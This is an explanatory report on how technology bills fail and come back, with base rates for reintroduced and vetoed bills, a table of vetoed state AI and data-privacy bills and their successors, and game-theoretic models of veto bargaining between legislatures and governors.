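# Second attempts after failed technology legislation, and what AI bills can learn from them

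## How a bill fails and what counts as a second attempt

A bill is a proposed law that a member of a legislature has formally introduced. Most bills in Congress and the state legislatures fail, and sponsors often bring them back. Many technology and safety laws began as bills that failed. California's 2025 statute on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using the most computing power, followed a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. A second attempt is a later bill, called the successor bill, that is introduced in the same legislature after an earlier bill died or was vetoed and that addresses the same problem with at least part of the same remedy.

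The changes a sponsor can usefully make to a failed bill depend on where it stopped and who stopped it. The record of the objection ranges from clear to almost nonexistent, depending on the stage.

### Where bills die

A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path, which begins in committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can examine, so its chair decides which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority in favor, so few bills lose a committee vote. Bills that fail in committee usually do so because the chair never takes them up. An outsider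 can then tell little more than that the chair had other priorities. The chair may have been protecting an industry or saving time for a bill with better prospects. The sponsor may never have expected progress if it was a message bill, introduced to show a position to voters or allies.

Inaction is also the most common fate of bills that have passed one chamber. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed the more than 700 House-passed bills that reached the Senate in each Congress from 2017 to 2023. Between 56 and 61 percent died without any Senate action, while only 2 to 5 percent died on the Senate floor.

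A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor, and in the House the majority party's leaders control the schedule. They bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. For most other bills, the Rules Committee writes the terms of debate and a simple majority is enough. A bill that leaves committee but never gets a House vote has therefore usually failed to win over the leadership, however many members support it. A bill that loses under suspension may still have majority support.

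Power is more widely spread in the Senate. The majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to take up a bill, but any senator can refuse, and a senator who warns of a refusal in advance has placed a "hold". Without consent, senators can prolong debate on most questions indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. Ending one takes a cloture vote of three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators. If the cloture vote fails, the bill's sponsor learns who objects and how many votes are missing. A hold may come from just one senator, with whom the sponsor can bargain.

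The 60-vote threshold has survived pressure from both parties in 2026. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported in August that President Trump wanted Senate Republicans to abolish the legislative filibuster and pass a voter-identification bill. By December, Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) reported that Democrats were weighing five approaches to changing the filibuster, though Trump's veto could keep even a sweeping change from having any effect until 2029.

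Both chambers must pass the same text before a bill goes to the president. They settle differences by sending amendments back and forth or by appointing a conference committee to write a compromise. A bill that dies at this stage had majority support in each chamber for some version of it, so the dispute is usually about particular provisions, which anyone can find by comparing the two texts. State legislatures follow broadly the same sequence under their own rules, and a bill can pass both houses there and still die. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that this happened in 2026 to a California bill to encourage condominium building.

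Other bills run out of time. This can happen without a determined opponent, though opponents who know the calendar can also delay a bill instead of voting against it. Volden and Wiseman counted the House-passed bills that cleared a Senate committee and then died on the Senate floor. They found 54 in the 2017–2019 Congress and 24 in the 2021–2023 Congress. Many such bills became law in a later Congress.

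### Vetoes and overrides

A president who receives a bill has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. In a regular veto, the president returns the bill to the chamber where it began, with a written statement of objections called the veto message. Congress can override the veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber at any time before that Congress ends.

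A pocket veto is possible only when Congress has adjourned within the ten days, so that the president cannot return the bill. If the president leaves it unsigned, the bill dies without formal objections, and Congress cannot override the veto. To enact the measure, Congress has to make a second attempt by introducing it as a new bill, passing it through both chambers and presenting it to the president again.

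*Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (Stuessy, 2019) counts 1,510 regular and 1,066 pocket vetoes between 1789 and July 2019. Congress overrode 111 of the regular vetoes, or 7.4 percent. That figure understates the odds of an override for modern legislation, because most vetoes before 1961 were of private bills (those benefiting specified persons or companies), which Congress rarely fought for. From 1961 on, Congress overrode 38 of 245 regular vetoes, or 15.5 percent. Presidents also shape bills earlier by threatening a veto in a Statement of Administration Policy, which the White House typically issues shortly before floor action. Veto counts don't include bills that sponsors drop after such a threat.

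Governors can also veto bills, and the vote needed to override a veto varies by state. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in June 2026 that 37 states require a two-thirds vote, seven require three-fifths, and six require a simple majority. In Kentucky, where a simple majority is enough, Republican legislators overrode nearly all of a Democratic governor's vetoes in the 2025–2026 sessions. In Kansas, where Republicans hold a supermajority, they overrode about two-thirds of their governor's vetoes.

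California's legislature often has the votes to override a veto, but it has not overridden one since 1979. CalMatters found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses by more than the two-thirds an override requires. CalMatters also wrote that the legislature had not attempted an override since 1979, which is mistaken. *Blakeslee Attempts Veto Override* (Vassar, 2012) records a January 2012 vote on a bill by Senator Sam Blakeslee that Governor Jerry Brown had vetoed. The override failed, 13 to 22.

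The people CalMatters interviewed gave several explanations for legislators' reluctance to override vetoes. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, said that a governor who is overridden tends to retaliate by vetoing more bills, especially those of members who voted for the override. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at San Diego, suggested that legislators are happy to let the governor veto a bill they would rather not vote against. If Kousser is right, a lopsided vote before a veto overstates the support for a bill, and a sponsor should not treat it as a mandate. Senator Scott Wiener, whose bill to license drug-price intermediaries had passed 70–0 and 38–2, called the reluctance cultural because members expect to work things out with the governor beforehand.

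Legislators can still formally override a veto. The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2025) prints veto messages together with the question whether each bill shall become law "notwithstanding the objections of the Governor". In practice, sponsors get the bill passed again. La (2026), in *Newsom shot down these proposals. They’re back on his desk*, described several such bills, including one on disclosing data centers' water use that was nearly identical to one Newsom had vetoed in 2025. Public opposition to data centers had grown since then.

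A veto message gives a fuller statement of the objection to a bill than any other kind of failure produces. Of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024, he rejected 30 percent over the budget, 27 percent over policy, and 22 percent as unnecessary or as intruding on agencies or local governments, according to an analysis by the lobbyist Chris Micheli that CalMatters cited. In 2025 he used the word "duplicative" 16 times across 123 vetoes, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet. Each objection calls for a different change to the bill, and sponsors sometimes accept the objection. Juan Alanis, a Republican assemblymember, said he saw the governor's point about cost and would take it into account when he tried again. A message may also be incomplete, because CalMatters has observed that Newsom blocks some bills when powerful interests oppose them, and a governor is unlikely to put that in writing.

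### What counts as a second attempt

Failed bills come back in several forms. A sponsor may reintroduce the same text or a narrower version. One provision may pass inside another law, or a different legislator may write a new bill that keeps part of the old remedy. Any estimate of how often second attempts succeed depends on which of these the researcher counts as second attempts.

*The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller, 2018), a study of House bills from 1979 to 2015, counts a bill as recycled only if the same sponsor had introduced it before under the same title. The rule is easy to apply to a large dataset, but González-Aller acknowledges that it excludes bills taken up by a new sponsor. For example, when control of the House changed in the 1990s, the Child Support Responsibility Act moved from Patricia Schroeder, a Democrat, to Nancy Johnson, a Republican. Lois Capps likewise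 won her late husband's seat and reintroduced his Medicare bill for people with a fatal nerve disease.

Titles are also unreliable. *BillSum* (2019), a dataset of American bills for training summarization software, contains bills with identical titles, some of them unrelated and others reintroductions with much altered text. A bill's title can also change as it moves through Congress. H.R. 1424 began in 2007 as a measure to make insurers cover mental illness like other illness. In 2008 Congress used that popular bill to pass an unpopular financial rescue, and it reached the president as the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act with the insurance rule still in it.

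A definition that required only that two bills address the same problem would be too broad. Burstein, Bauldry and Froese, in a 2005 passage that González-Aller quotes, argue that bills offering different solutions to one problem are not the same proposal. A second attempt must therefore also share the first bill's remedy. Copies in other states do not count because different officials, with different objections, decide whether they become law.

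Provisions enacted inside other laws are the hardest to count, and they have become common. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues found in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. The other measure is often a must-pass bill, a large law such as a budget or defense act that Congress has strong reasons to enact. By Volden and Wiseman's count, the number of senators' bills that got past the committee stage and became law this way rose from 36 in 2017–2019 to 102 in 2021–2023. A tally by bill number would record all of these as failures. However, not all of them are second attempts. If the first bill was still pending when its language was added to another, the sponsor was still making the first attempt.

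### Two tests of descent

Researchers can establish that one bill descends from another by looking for shared wording or by comparing what the provisions do.

The search for shared wording, known as text reuse, resembles plagiarism detection. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, applied it to the bills of 2009–2010 to find the sources of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. They split the bills into 119,704 sections and looked for pairs that shared ten consecutive words. The program extends each match outward from those words, raising a score for each matching character and lowering it for each mismatch, and stops when there are too many mismatches. It can therefore find matches despite small edits. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, and only four of those bills became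 law on their own.

Wilkerson and colleagues checked the program against human readers, who judged whether 3,400 matches contained the same policy idea, meaning a similar grant of legal authority. The program found 97 percent of the true matches, but only 65 percent of the matches it flagged were true. Most of the false matches were boilerplate, such as stock language on reports and commissions, and the team improved its filter before producing the counts above. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) also finds that templates can make bills with unrelated policies look alike. The 97 percent figure covers only pairs that already shared wording, so the method can entirely miss an old idea that a sponsor has rewritten in new language. The method suits large counts, and *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) relies on it to identify reintroduced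 bills across twenty years.

Comparing bills provision by provision is slower and depends on judgment. The reader lists whom the first bill covered, what it required, who could enforce it and with what penalty, then marks each item in the successor as kept, weakened, strengthened or missing. In an example from Wilkerson and colleagues, a Senate bill that never left committee would have had employers "make reasonable efforts" to give nursing mothers a private place other than a bathroom. The program correctly matched it to a section of the Affordable Care Act, but the enacted section drops the phrase about reasonable efforts and tells employers to provide the place, which is a firmer duty in similar wording. Comparing provisions is the better test for a single pair of bills, where a few words can decide how much a sponsor gave up.

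### Three measures of success

The simplest measure of a second attempt is whether it became law. By that measure alone, a bill counts as a complete success even if its sponsor gave up everything of substance.

Measuring the share of the original content that survived corrects for this, but there is no obvious unit to measure it in. Counting provisions gives a reporting duty the same weight as a ban, so the share can be high even when the bill has lost its most important provision. A high share also isn't always desirable, because removing a provision improves the bill if the objections to it were sound.

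Effect once in force is the change a law causes in the conduct of those it covers. It can come long after enactment, or never. California Globe reported that more and more California bills become operative only if a later bill or budget funds them, so a bill can be signed and still do nothing. Agencies must also interpret a law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* notes that a court may have to settle its meaning if someone challenges an agency's reading. Effect is the hardest of the three to establish, because companies may already have been doing what the law requires.

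### Preemption and the private right of action

Two disputes recur most often in technology bills. One is over preemption, which occurs when a higher level of law displaces state or local law on the same subject. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. States can do much the same to their cities. A federal statute may set a floor, which lets states impose stricter requirements, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

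Companies that sell nationally argue that fifty sets of rules are costly and sometimes contradictory. State officials and consumer groups answer that states often act first, and that a weak federal law barring stricter state rules would erase protections people already have. The disagreement tends to grow over time, because each new state law gives industry another reason to want a federal one and gives that state's members of Congress something to defend.

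The other dispute is over the private right of action, a provision that lets harmed individuals sue. Without it, enforcement rests with public officials such as an attorney general. The workplace-breastfeeding language that Wilkerson and colleagues reprint includes such a right. It lets "any employee who is harmed" ask a court to stop the violation and grant equitable relief, meaning remedies such as court orders rather than ordinary damages. Drafters can widen the right by allowing damages, or narrow it by confining it to certain violations or giving a company time to fix a fault before anyone sues.

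Supporters of letting individuals sue argue that public agencies lack the staff, and sometimes the will, to pursue most violations. Opponents expect suits over technical breaches, settlements of weak claims by firms that cannot afford a trial, and conflicting readings of the same law in different courts. In Congress, negotiators sometimes offer companies a uniform national rule in return for allowing these suits. That bargain can lose the votes of members who will not accept preempting state laws and of members who will not accept the lawsuits.

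## How often failed and vetoed bills later become law

A base rate is the share of bills in a defined class that reach a given outcome. Base rates for second attempts vary a good deal by class, so a sponsor who picks the wrong class can badly misjudge a bill's chances.

### The share of all bills that become law

González-Aller found that only 4 percent of the 73,303 bills introduced in the House between 1995 and 2015 reached the president's desk. From 1979 to 2015, the House passed 10,378 of 105,636 public House bills, or just under 10 percent.

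These averages combine subjects with very different success rates. In figures from Volden and Wiseman, cited by González-Aller, 905 of 8,693 public lands bills became law in the Congresses from 1973 to 2003 (10.4 percent), compared with 84 of 6,305 social welfare bills (1.3 percent). The rate for most subjects was between 1.5 and 3 percent. The averages also mix contested bills with easy ones. The odds of becoming law were more than six times as high for minor bills, such as those that name buildings, as for otherwise similar bills. The sponsor of a bill to regulate an industry should therefore expect worse odds than average.

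State bills become law more often than federal bills. MultiState counted 191,600 bills in the 2025–2026 state sessions, of which 9.7 percent reached a governor. Governors vetoed 4.4 percent of those that did, which leaves about 9 percent of all bills as law or awaiting a decision. The count dates from June 2026, when about a fifth of the states were still in session, so the final share will differ somewhat.

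### Bills that members introduce again

González-Aller's study gives the most detailed figures on reintroduction, though it counts a bill as a repeat only when the same sponsor reintroduces it under the same title. Between 1979 and 2015, members introduced about 80 percent of titles only once, about 15 percent twice and 3 percent three times. Repeats become more common over a career, and by a member's tenth year they make up about 27 percent of the bills the member introduces.

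The true share of repeated proposals must be higher, because the rule misses many of them. Over 17 years, Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard introduced twelve bills, under five titles, to give survivors of domestic abuse job protection and unemployment insurance. Under the rule, these count as five separate proposals, three of which she never repeated. The rule also misses bills that change sponsors. Three caucuses of minority lawmakers take turns sponsoring the Health Equity and Accountability Act, a bill on racial disparities in health care. It was introduced in the House eight times between 2003 and 2018, with a different sponsor each of the first seven times.

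To find out whether repeats do worse, González-Aller used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) The model held constant the sponsor's party, seniority, committee posts and ideology, as well as the bill's importance and number of cosponsors. Each further introduction went with lower odds at every stage:

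| Stage | Coefficient | Change in odds per further introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving committee | −0.12 | about 11% lower |
| Passing the House | −0.17 | about 16% lower |
| Becoming law | −0.24 | about 21% lower |

All three results are statistically significant at the 1 percent level, but the effects are modest. If a new bill has a 4 percent chance of becoming law, the last coefficient implies a chance of about 3.2 percent on the second introduction and 2.5 percent on the third. Because nearly all bills struggle the first time too, the results don't fully support González-Aller's conclusion that bills either succeed the first time or struggle afterwards.

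Experience does not seem to help members much with repeated bills. Their success with new bills rises with seniority, but their success with repeated bills peaks in their second year in the House and then declines. González-Aller takes this as a sign that members learn to write bills that pass on the first try, for instance by drafting them to go to a committee they sit on. Bills that went to the sponsor's own committee had about 21 percent lower odds of needing a repeat.

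Bills on civil rights, crime and family matters, social welfare, labor and health were the most likely to be repeated, and few bills on these subjects pass. Bills on defense, public lands, transportation and foreign trade were less likely to be repeated. Members with more extreme voting records were more likely to introduce bills that they later repeated. These patterns suggest that repeated bills were harder to pass from the start, in ways that a statistical model can only partly account for.

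Sponsors also choose which failures to bring back. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House*, the text-reuse study of bills from 2003 to 2023, finds that members are more likely to reintroduce bills that attracted many cosponsors, especially cosponsors who signed early or sat on the relevant committee. Public and media attention also mattered. An earlier version covering 2003 to 2019, *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), found that members gave extra weight to support from their own party. Both versions explain which bills return rather than how many of them pass. If members tend to drop the failures that nobody supported, the bills that come back should be stronger than the average failed bill, yet González-Aller finds that they still do slightly worse than new bills.

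### Following the proposal instead of the bill

Counting bills understates how often proposals eventually become law, because each reintroduction counts as a separate bill. If a member introduces a proposal in five successive Congresses and it passes on the fifth try, the success rate is 20 percent when counted by bill and 100 percent when counted by proposal.

The Newborn Screening Saves Lives Act, which dealt with testing newborns for disorders, followed nearly this path. According to González-Aller, members introduced it in both chambers in three successive Congresses, but no committee acted on it. In the fourth, the 2007–2009 Congress, a House committee took up the House bill and sent it to the floor, but the Senate's version reached the president first and became law. A study that looked only at House bills would count four failures, even though the proposal became law.

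A proposal can also pass under another sponsor's name. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* gives the example of a car safety bill by Senator Abraham Ribicoff, which stalled in committee. Warren Magnuson, who sat on the committee, then put much of the bill's language into his own, which became law in 1966.

Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, tried to avoid the problem by changing the unit of study to the policy proposal, which they defined as a set of identical or nearly identical bills introduced in one or more Congresses. They drew a stratified random sample of 60 proposals from the 1989–1990 Congress. They searched the summaries of earlier bills for each proposal's first appearance, then followed the proposal forward until Congress enacted it or members stopped introducing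 it.

They found that proposals generally stayed on the agenda for only a short time. Most never get the long series of attempts that made newborn screening a law, so it is hard to say what persistence would achieve if more sponsors tried it. Some sponsors may have given up on bills that could have passed, while others may have judged correctly that theirs never would.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) was a broader study of the issues lobbyists were working on, whether or not a bill existed. The team had no list of issues to sample from, because most issues raised in Washington die from lack of attention. They instead sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The answers gave them 98 issues, from trade relations with China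 to the payment of clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed the issues across two Congresses, or about four years.

Little happened on most of the issues. Baumgartner and colleagues identified 214 "sides", each a set of people and organizations that wanted the same outcome, and the most common goal was to protect existing policy from a proposed change. Defending existing policy was also one of the best single predictors of success, better than money. A sponsor making a second attempt faces the same disadvantage as on the first, because the law has not changed and its defenders still only need to prevent a vote. Four years is also a short time to judge persistence, since the newborn screening bill would have looked like a failure after two Congresses.

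### Why repeated bills can look hopeless when persistence pays

Repeated bills may succeed less often partly because bills that pass the first time don't need a second attempt, so the bills that are tried again include a larger share that never had a chance of passing.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals, 100 are live, meaning that each has a 30 percent chance of passing every time a sponsor introduces it. The other 900 are dead and have no chance, perhaps because a committee chair will never allow a vote. In this example, sponsors reintroduce every proposal that fails.

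| Attempt | Live proposals left | All proposals left | Number that pass | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Second | 70 | 970 | 21 | 2.2% |
| Third | 49 | 949 | about 15 | 1.5% |

The overall rate falls by half over three attempts, although no proposal has become harder to pass. A live proposal has about a 34 percent chance of failing three times in a row (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so it has a 66 percent chance of passing within three attempts. An observer who saw only the last column would advise every sponsor to give up after the first failure, which would be poor advice for the sponsors of live proposals.

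In this example, the odds of success fall by about 28 percent between the first attempt and the second. González-Aller estimated that the odds of becoming law fell by about 21 percent with each introduction. A mixture of live and dead proposals could therefore produce a decline as large as the one in the House data, even if repetition itself did no harm. But a bill may also lose ground between attempts because its opponents organize or its supporters lose interest, and the House figures cannot separate these causes.

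The example's result depends on the assumption that sponsors reintroduce every failed proposal. If the sponsors of half the dead proposals gave up after the first failure, 450 dead and 70 live proposals would remain, and the success rate on the second attempt would rise to 4 percent. The evidence that members prefer to reintroduce bills with many cosponsors suggests that some sorting of this kind happens. The example also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. If the same chair blocks a live bill three times for the same reason, the second and third attempts may add little to its chance of passing.

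A sponsor who cannot tell whether a bill is live or dead has little reason to expect a later attempt to succeed. A proposal drawn at random from the 1,000 has only a 6.6 percent chance of passing within three attempts. The chance that it is live falls from 10 percent to about 7 percent after one failure and to about 5 percent after two. Trying again is worthwhile when there is separate evidence that the bill is live. There is a good deal of such evidence for a bill that passed both chambers and was then vetoed, but little for one that never had a hearing.

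### What happens after a veto

*The Presidential Veto* summarizes Cameron's research on 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of the measures that Congress passed, but the rate was as high as 20 percent for very important bills when the president's party did not control Congress.

Congress tried to override about half of the regular vetoes in that period, and about 45 percent of those attempts succeeded. This implies that Congress enacted a little over a fifth of these bills over the president's objection, so they did not need a second attempt. For consequential bills under divided government, Congress attempted an override about 80 percent of the time.

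Cameron writes that Congress has many times revised vetoed bills and passed them again, but generally only the most consequential ones. A veto usually ends a lesser bill, which he attributes to congressional leaders' unwillingness to use floor time twice on a minor measure. A bill's importance is therefore a better guide to its prospects after a veto than any average over all 434. Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of anonymous student notes on his book, reports that Congress made some concession in 80 percent of the bills it passed again. The site does not vouch for the accuracy of its notes, so the figure is only a rough indication.

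State veto rates depend heavily on whether they are measured against all bills introduced or only those that reached a governor. Nationally, governors vetoed 4.4 percent of the bills that reached them, or about 0.4 percent of all bills introduced. Five states accounted for about three-quarters of the vetoes. MultiState ranks Colorado first by share of introduced bills vetoed, at 7.98 percent, and California second, at 3.31 percent. California's rate is much higher among bills that reached the governor, as Governor Newsom vetoed 123 of 917 in 2025, or about 13 percent. The rate among bills that reached the governor is the relevant one for a sponsor whose bill has just passed both houses.

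One party controls both the legislature and the governorship in Colorado and California, as it does in six of the ten states with the highest veto rates. Many vetoed state bills therefore come from legislators in the governor's own party. When these legislators try again, they can expect to still hold a majority and to face the same governor or another from their party.

### State AI and data bills vetoed from 2023 to 2025

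The table below lists prominent state bills vetoed between 2023 and 2025 that would have regulated how companies build or use AI systems or handle personal data. It leaves out bills on election deepfakes, social media and government use of AI. A later bill counts as a success if it kept at least part of the vetoed bill's remedy and became law by the end of 2025.

| Vetoed bill | Subject | Veto | Successor and outcome by the end of 2025 |
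|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Human safety operators in self-driving trucks | September 2023 | AB 2286, vetoed |
| California AB 2286 | Same | September 2024 | AB 33, not enacted |
| Vermont H.121 | General data privacy and design rules to protect children | June 2024 | S.69, with the children's rules only, enacted |
| California AB 3048 | Browser and phone settings that refuse the sale of personal data | September 2024 | AB 566, for browsers only, enacted |
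| California AB 1949 | Personal data of minors | September 2024 | None enacted |
| California SB 1047 | Safety duties for frontier developers | September 2024 | SB 53, narrower, enacted |
| Virginia HB 2094 | AI used in high-stakes decisions about people | March 2025 | No new regular session before the cutoff |
| Colorado HB 25-1004 | Algorithms that help landlords set rents | May 2025 | No new regular session before the cutoff |
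| California SB 7 | Automated decisions about workers | October 2025 | No new regular session before the cutoff |
| California AB 1064 | Children's use of companion chatbots | October 2025 | No new regular session before the cutoff |
| New York S.929 | Health data | December 2025 | No new regular session before the cutoff |

The vetoes of 2023 and 2024 covered five proposals, counting the two truck bills as one because they were successive versions of the same proposal. Three of the five had become law by the end of 2025. The result would be three in six if the truck bills were counted separately, or two in five if Vermont's law were excluded because it left out the general privacy rules that made up most of the vetoed bill. These counts exclude the five proposals vetoed in 2025, which had no chance to become law before the cutoff. Including them would lower the result to three in ten.

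Laws passed in 2026 could only add to the three successes. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) reports that Newsom signed 13 bills that year on how children and teenagers can use social media and AI. Their subject overlaps with that of the chatbot bill he vetoed in 2025, but that alone does not make any of them a successor to it.

The table's 60 percent success rate is far above the 4 percent of House bills that reach the president, but every bill in the table had already won majorities in both houses of its legislature, which most bills never do. All three successful second attempts were also narrower than the bills they replaced.

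Five cases are too few for a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample of a larger class, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. They are not a random sample, and four of the five come from California, where one governor issued the vetoes and the same party controlled the legislature throughout. The list also overrepresents prominent bills, whose organized supporters can pay for another campaign. Less visible bills probably return less often, as Cameron found for minor bills in Congress, so a complete list of vetoed AI and data bills would probably show a lower rate.

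## Bargaining after a veto: what sponsors learn and what they give up

After a governor vetoes a bill, its sponsor knows who stopped it and usually has the reasons in writing. The sponsor still has to work out how much to concede to avoid a second veto without giving up provisions the governor would have accepted. Political scientists call this process sequential veto bargaining, in which the legislature revises the vetoed bill, passes it again and presents it to the same executive.

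### A model of the veto

The standard model dates from a 1978 article by Romer and Rosenthal. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, apply it to presidents, but it works the same way for governors. The model places every possible policy on a line. Here, 0 stands for no regulation and 10 for the regulation the legislature wants most. The governor's ideal policy lies at some point g, and the governor always prefers policies closer to g.

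The legislature makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the governor vetoes it, policy stays at 0, which is a distance of g from the governor's ideal. The governor therefore signs any bill between 0 and 2g, since no point in that range is farther from g than 0 is. (The example assumes that a governor who is indifferent signs, and it leaves out overrides.)

A legislature that knows g never provokes a veto. It sends a bill at 6 to a governor whose ideal is 3, and a bill at 10 to a governor whose ideal is 5, and both governors sign. In the first case, the power to veto has moved policy from 10 to 6, so a governor who seldom vetoes bills may still have a lot of influence over them. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof by Primo that a fully informed legislature makes the same offer no matter how many chances it has to try again.

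The model can explain vetoes only if it includes some uncertainty. Suppose the legislature thinks that g is equally likely to be 3 or 5, and values each outcome by its position on the line, so that a law at 6 is worth 6 and no law is worth 0. A bill at 6 is safe, because either governor would sign it. A bill at 10 with no second chance is worth only 5 on average, because it is vetoed half the time. But if the legislature can answer a veto with a bill at 6, it gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 8. Trying for 10 first and falling back to 6 after a veto now looks much better than starting with the safe bill.

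### Why a governor may bluff

The average of 8 depends on a governor with g = 5 signing the first bill, but that governor has a good reason to veto it. A law at 10 is 5 away from the governor's ideal, the same distance as having no law. If a veto convinces the legislature that g is 3, the next bill will be at 6, only 1 away. Any chance of a second bill therefore makes the veto worthwhile. Cameron and McCarty call it a "strategic veto" when an executive rejects a bill that is preferable to existing policy, in the hope of getting a better one.

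A governor who bluffs risks never getting a second bill. Let r be the chance that the legislature drops the matter after a veto. A governor with g = 5 who vetoes the first bill ends up at an average distance of (1 − r) × 1 + r × 5, or 1 + 4r. Signing a first bill at x, where x is above 5, leaves the governor x − 5 away, so the governor signs any first bill up to 6 + 4r. Delay has the same effect as risk. If the governor values a law next year half as much as the same law today, the limit is 8, just as it is when r is one half.

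The table shows the toughest first bill this governor would sign, and what the legislature gets on average if it sends that bill and offers 6 after a veto.

| Chance that no second bill follows | Toughest first bill a governor with g = 5 signs | Legislature's average if g = 5 has a 50% chance | Legislature's average if g = 5 has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | 7 | 5.75 | 6.25 |
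| 50% | 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | 7 |

With even odds, the tough opening never does better than the safe bill at 6. It does better only if the legislature thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that g is 5. The tough opening's apparent gain came entirely from assuming that the governor would not bluff.

An executive who clearly prefers the tough bill to no bill has less reason to bluff. In Cameron and McCarty's two-round example, the more moderate of two possible presidents signs the tough bill if there is at least a 60 percent chance that bargaining will break down after a veto.

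Cameron found that the bills that usually return after a veto are the important ones, so an executive who vetoes one can reasonably expect another offer. Cameron and McCarty therefore expect important bills to be vetoed more often than minor ones, to lose less of their content when they return, and to be vetoed a second time more often. They also expect vetoes of important bills to become less common at the end of a session, when the executive can't hope for a later bill. By the same logic, a governor about to leave office has little to gain from a bluff.

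*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that a legislature need not lose most of its bargaining power through repeated concessions, even over many rounds. It can start with a weak bill that only a governor close to existing policy would accept. Suppose the governor's ideal level of regulation is either 4 or 7, and the legislature offers a bill slightly below 4. A governor who wants 4 signs it. A governor who wants 7 is as far from 4 as from 10, and so prefers to veto the weak bill and wait for a bill at 10. The veto reveals that the governor favors stronger regulation, so the legislature no longer has any reason to make concessions.

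Ali and colleagues call this "leapfrogging". It requires patient players and no limit on the number of offers, conditions that fit poorly with a legislature's fixed session and a governor's fixed term. Still, it shows that a veto doesn't always mean the bill went too far, so a sponsor has to read the governor's reasons before deciding which way to change the bill.

The reasons given in a veto message can amount to an offer. President Obama ended one veto message, quoted by Ali and colleagues, by promising to sign the bill if Congress addressed his concerns and sent it back. But a bluffing governor can also write a persuasive message, so a sponsor cannot tell from the message alone whether a smaller concession would have been enough.

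### Bills that invite a veto

The vetoes discussed so far resulted from a misjudgment or a bluff, but a legislature may also expect a veto and want one. *The politics of blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2001) adds to the model a voter who is unsure what the executive wants, while the legislature and the executive understand each other perfectly.

Suppose current policy is at 0, and the voter favors a law at 8 and believes the governor is a moderate, but the governor's ideal is 3. The legislature could get a law at 6 enacted. If it sends a bill at 8 instead, the governor vetoes it and the voter learns that the governor is less moderate than he seemed. Policy stays at 0, although both the legislature and the governor would have preferred a law at 5. The legislature gains from this only if it values the damage to the governor more than the law it gave up.

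In Cameron and McCarty's analysis, such vetoes require that voters be uncertain about the executive and that the executive care more about the policy than the legislature does. They also predict that these vetoes will be more common in election years and will lower the executive's popularity. Groseclose and McCarty tested the last prediction and found that presidents' approval ratings fell after major vetoes.

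Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, compared the two accounts directly. If Congress is still learning what the president will accept, observers should be unsure of a bill's fate on the day it passes. If Congress is seeking blame, they should see the veto coming. Gilmour read newspaper reports from the time of final passage for bills vetoed in six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all under divided government, meaning that the president's party did not control both chambers. He set aside 23 vetoes of minor or unreported bills and sorted the other 78:

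| What reports indicated at passage | Vetoes |
|---|---|
| Veto sure or expected | 30 |
| Veto threatened, with no sign of wavering | 17 |
| President's decision uncertain | 13 |
| Veto a surprise | 3 |
| Bill passed by two-thirds or more in both chambers, but no override | 9 |
| Congress overrode the veto | 6 |

Gilmour checked whether the reports were reliable by applying the same method to 86 contested bills that became law. Reporters had not called a veto certain for any of them, and only one had passed with a veto threat still standing. Presidents in this period therefore seldom made a threat at that late stage and then backed down.

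Gilmour judged that 28 of the sure or threatened vetoes fitted the blame account, because the bills had no realistic chance of becoming law and concerned popular issues such as family leave and tax cuts. He also examined twelve cases since the 1950s in which one president vetoed two bills on very similar subjects. In seven of them, observers had expected both vetoes. A 1959 housing bill is one of the better examples of learning. Congress scaled it back after each of two vetoes, and President Eisenhower accepted the third version.

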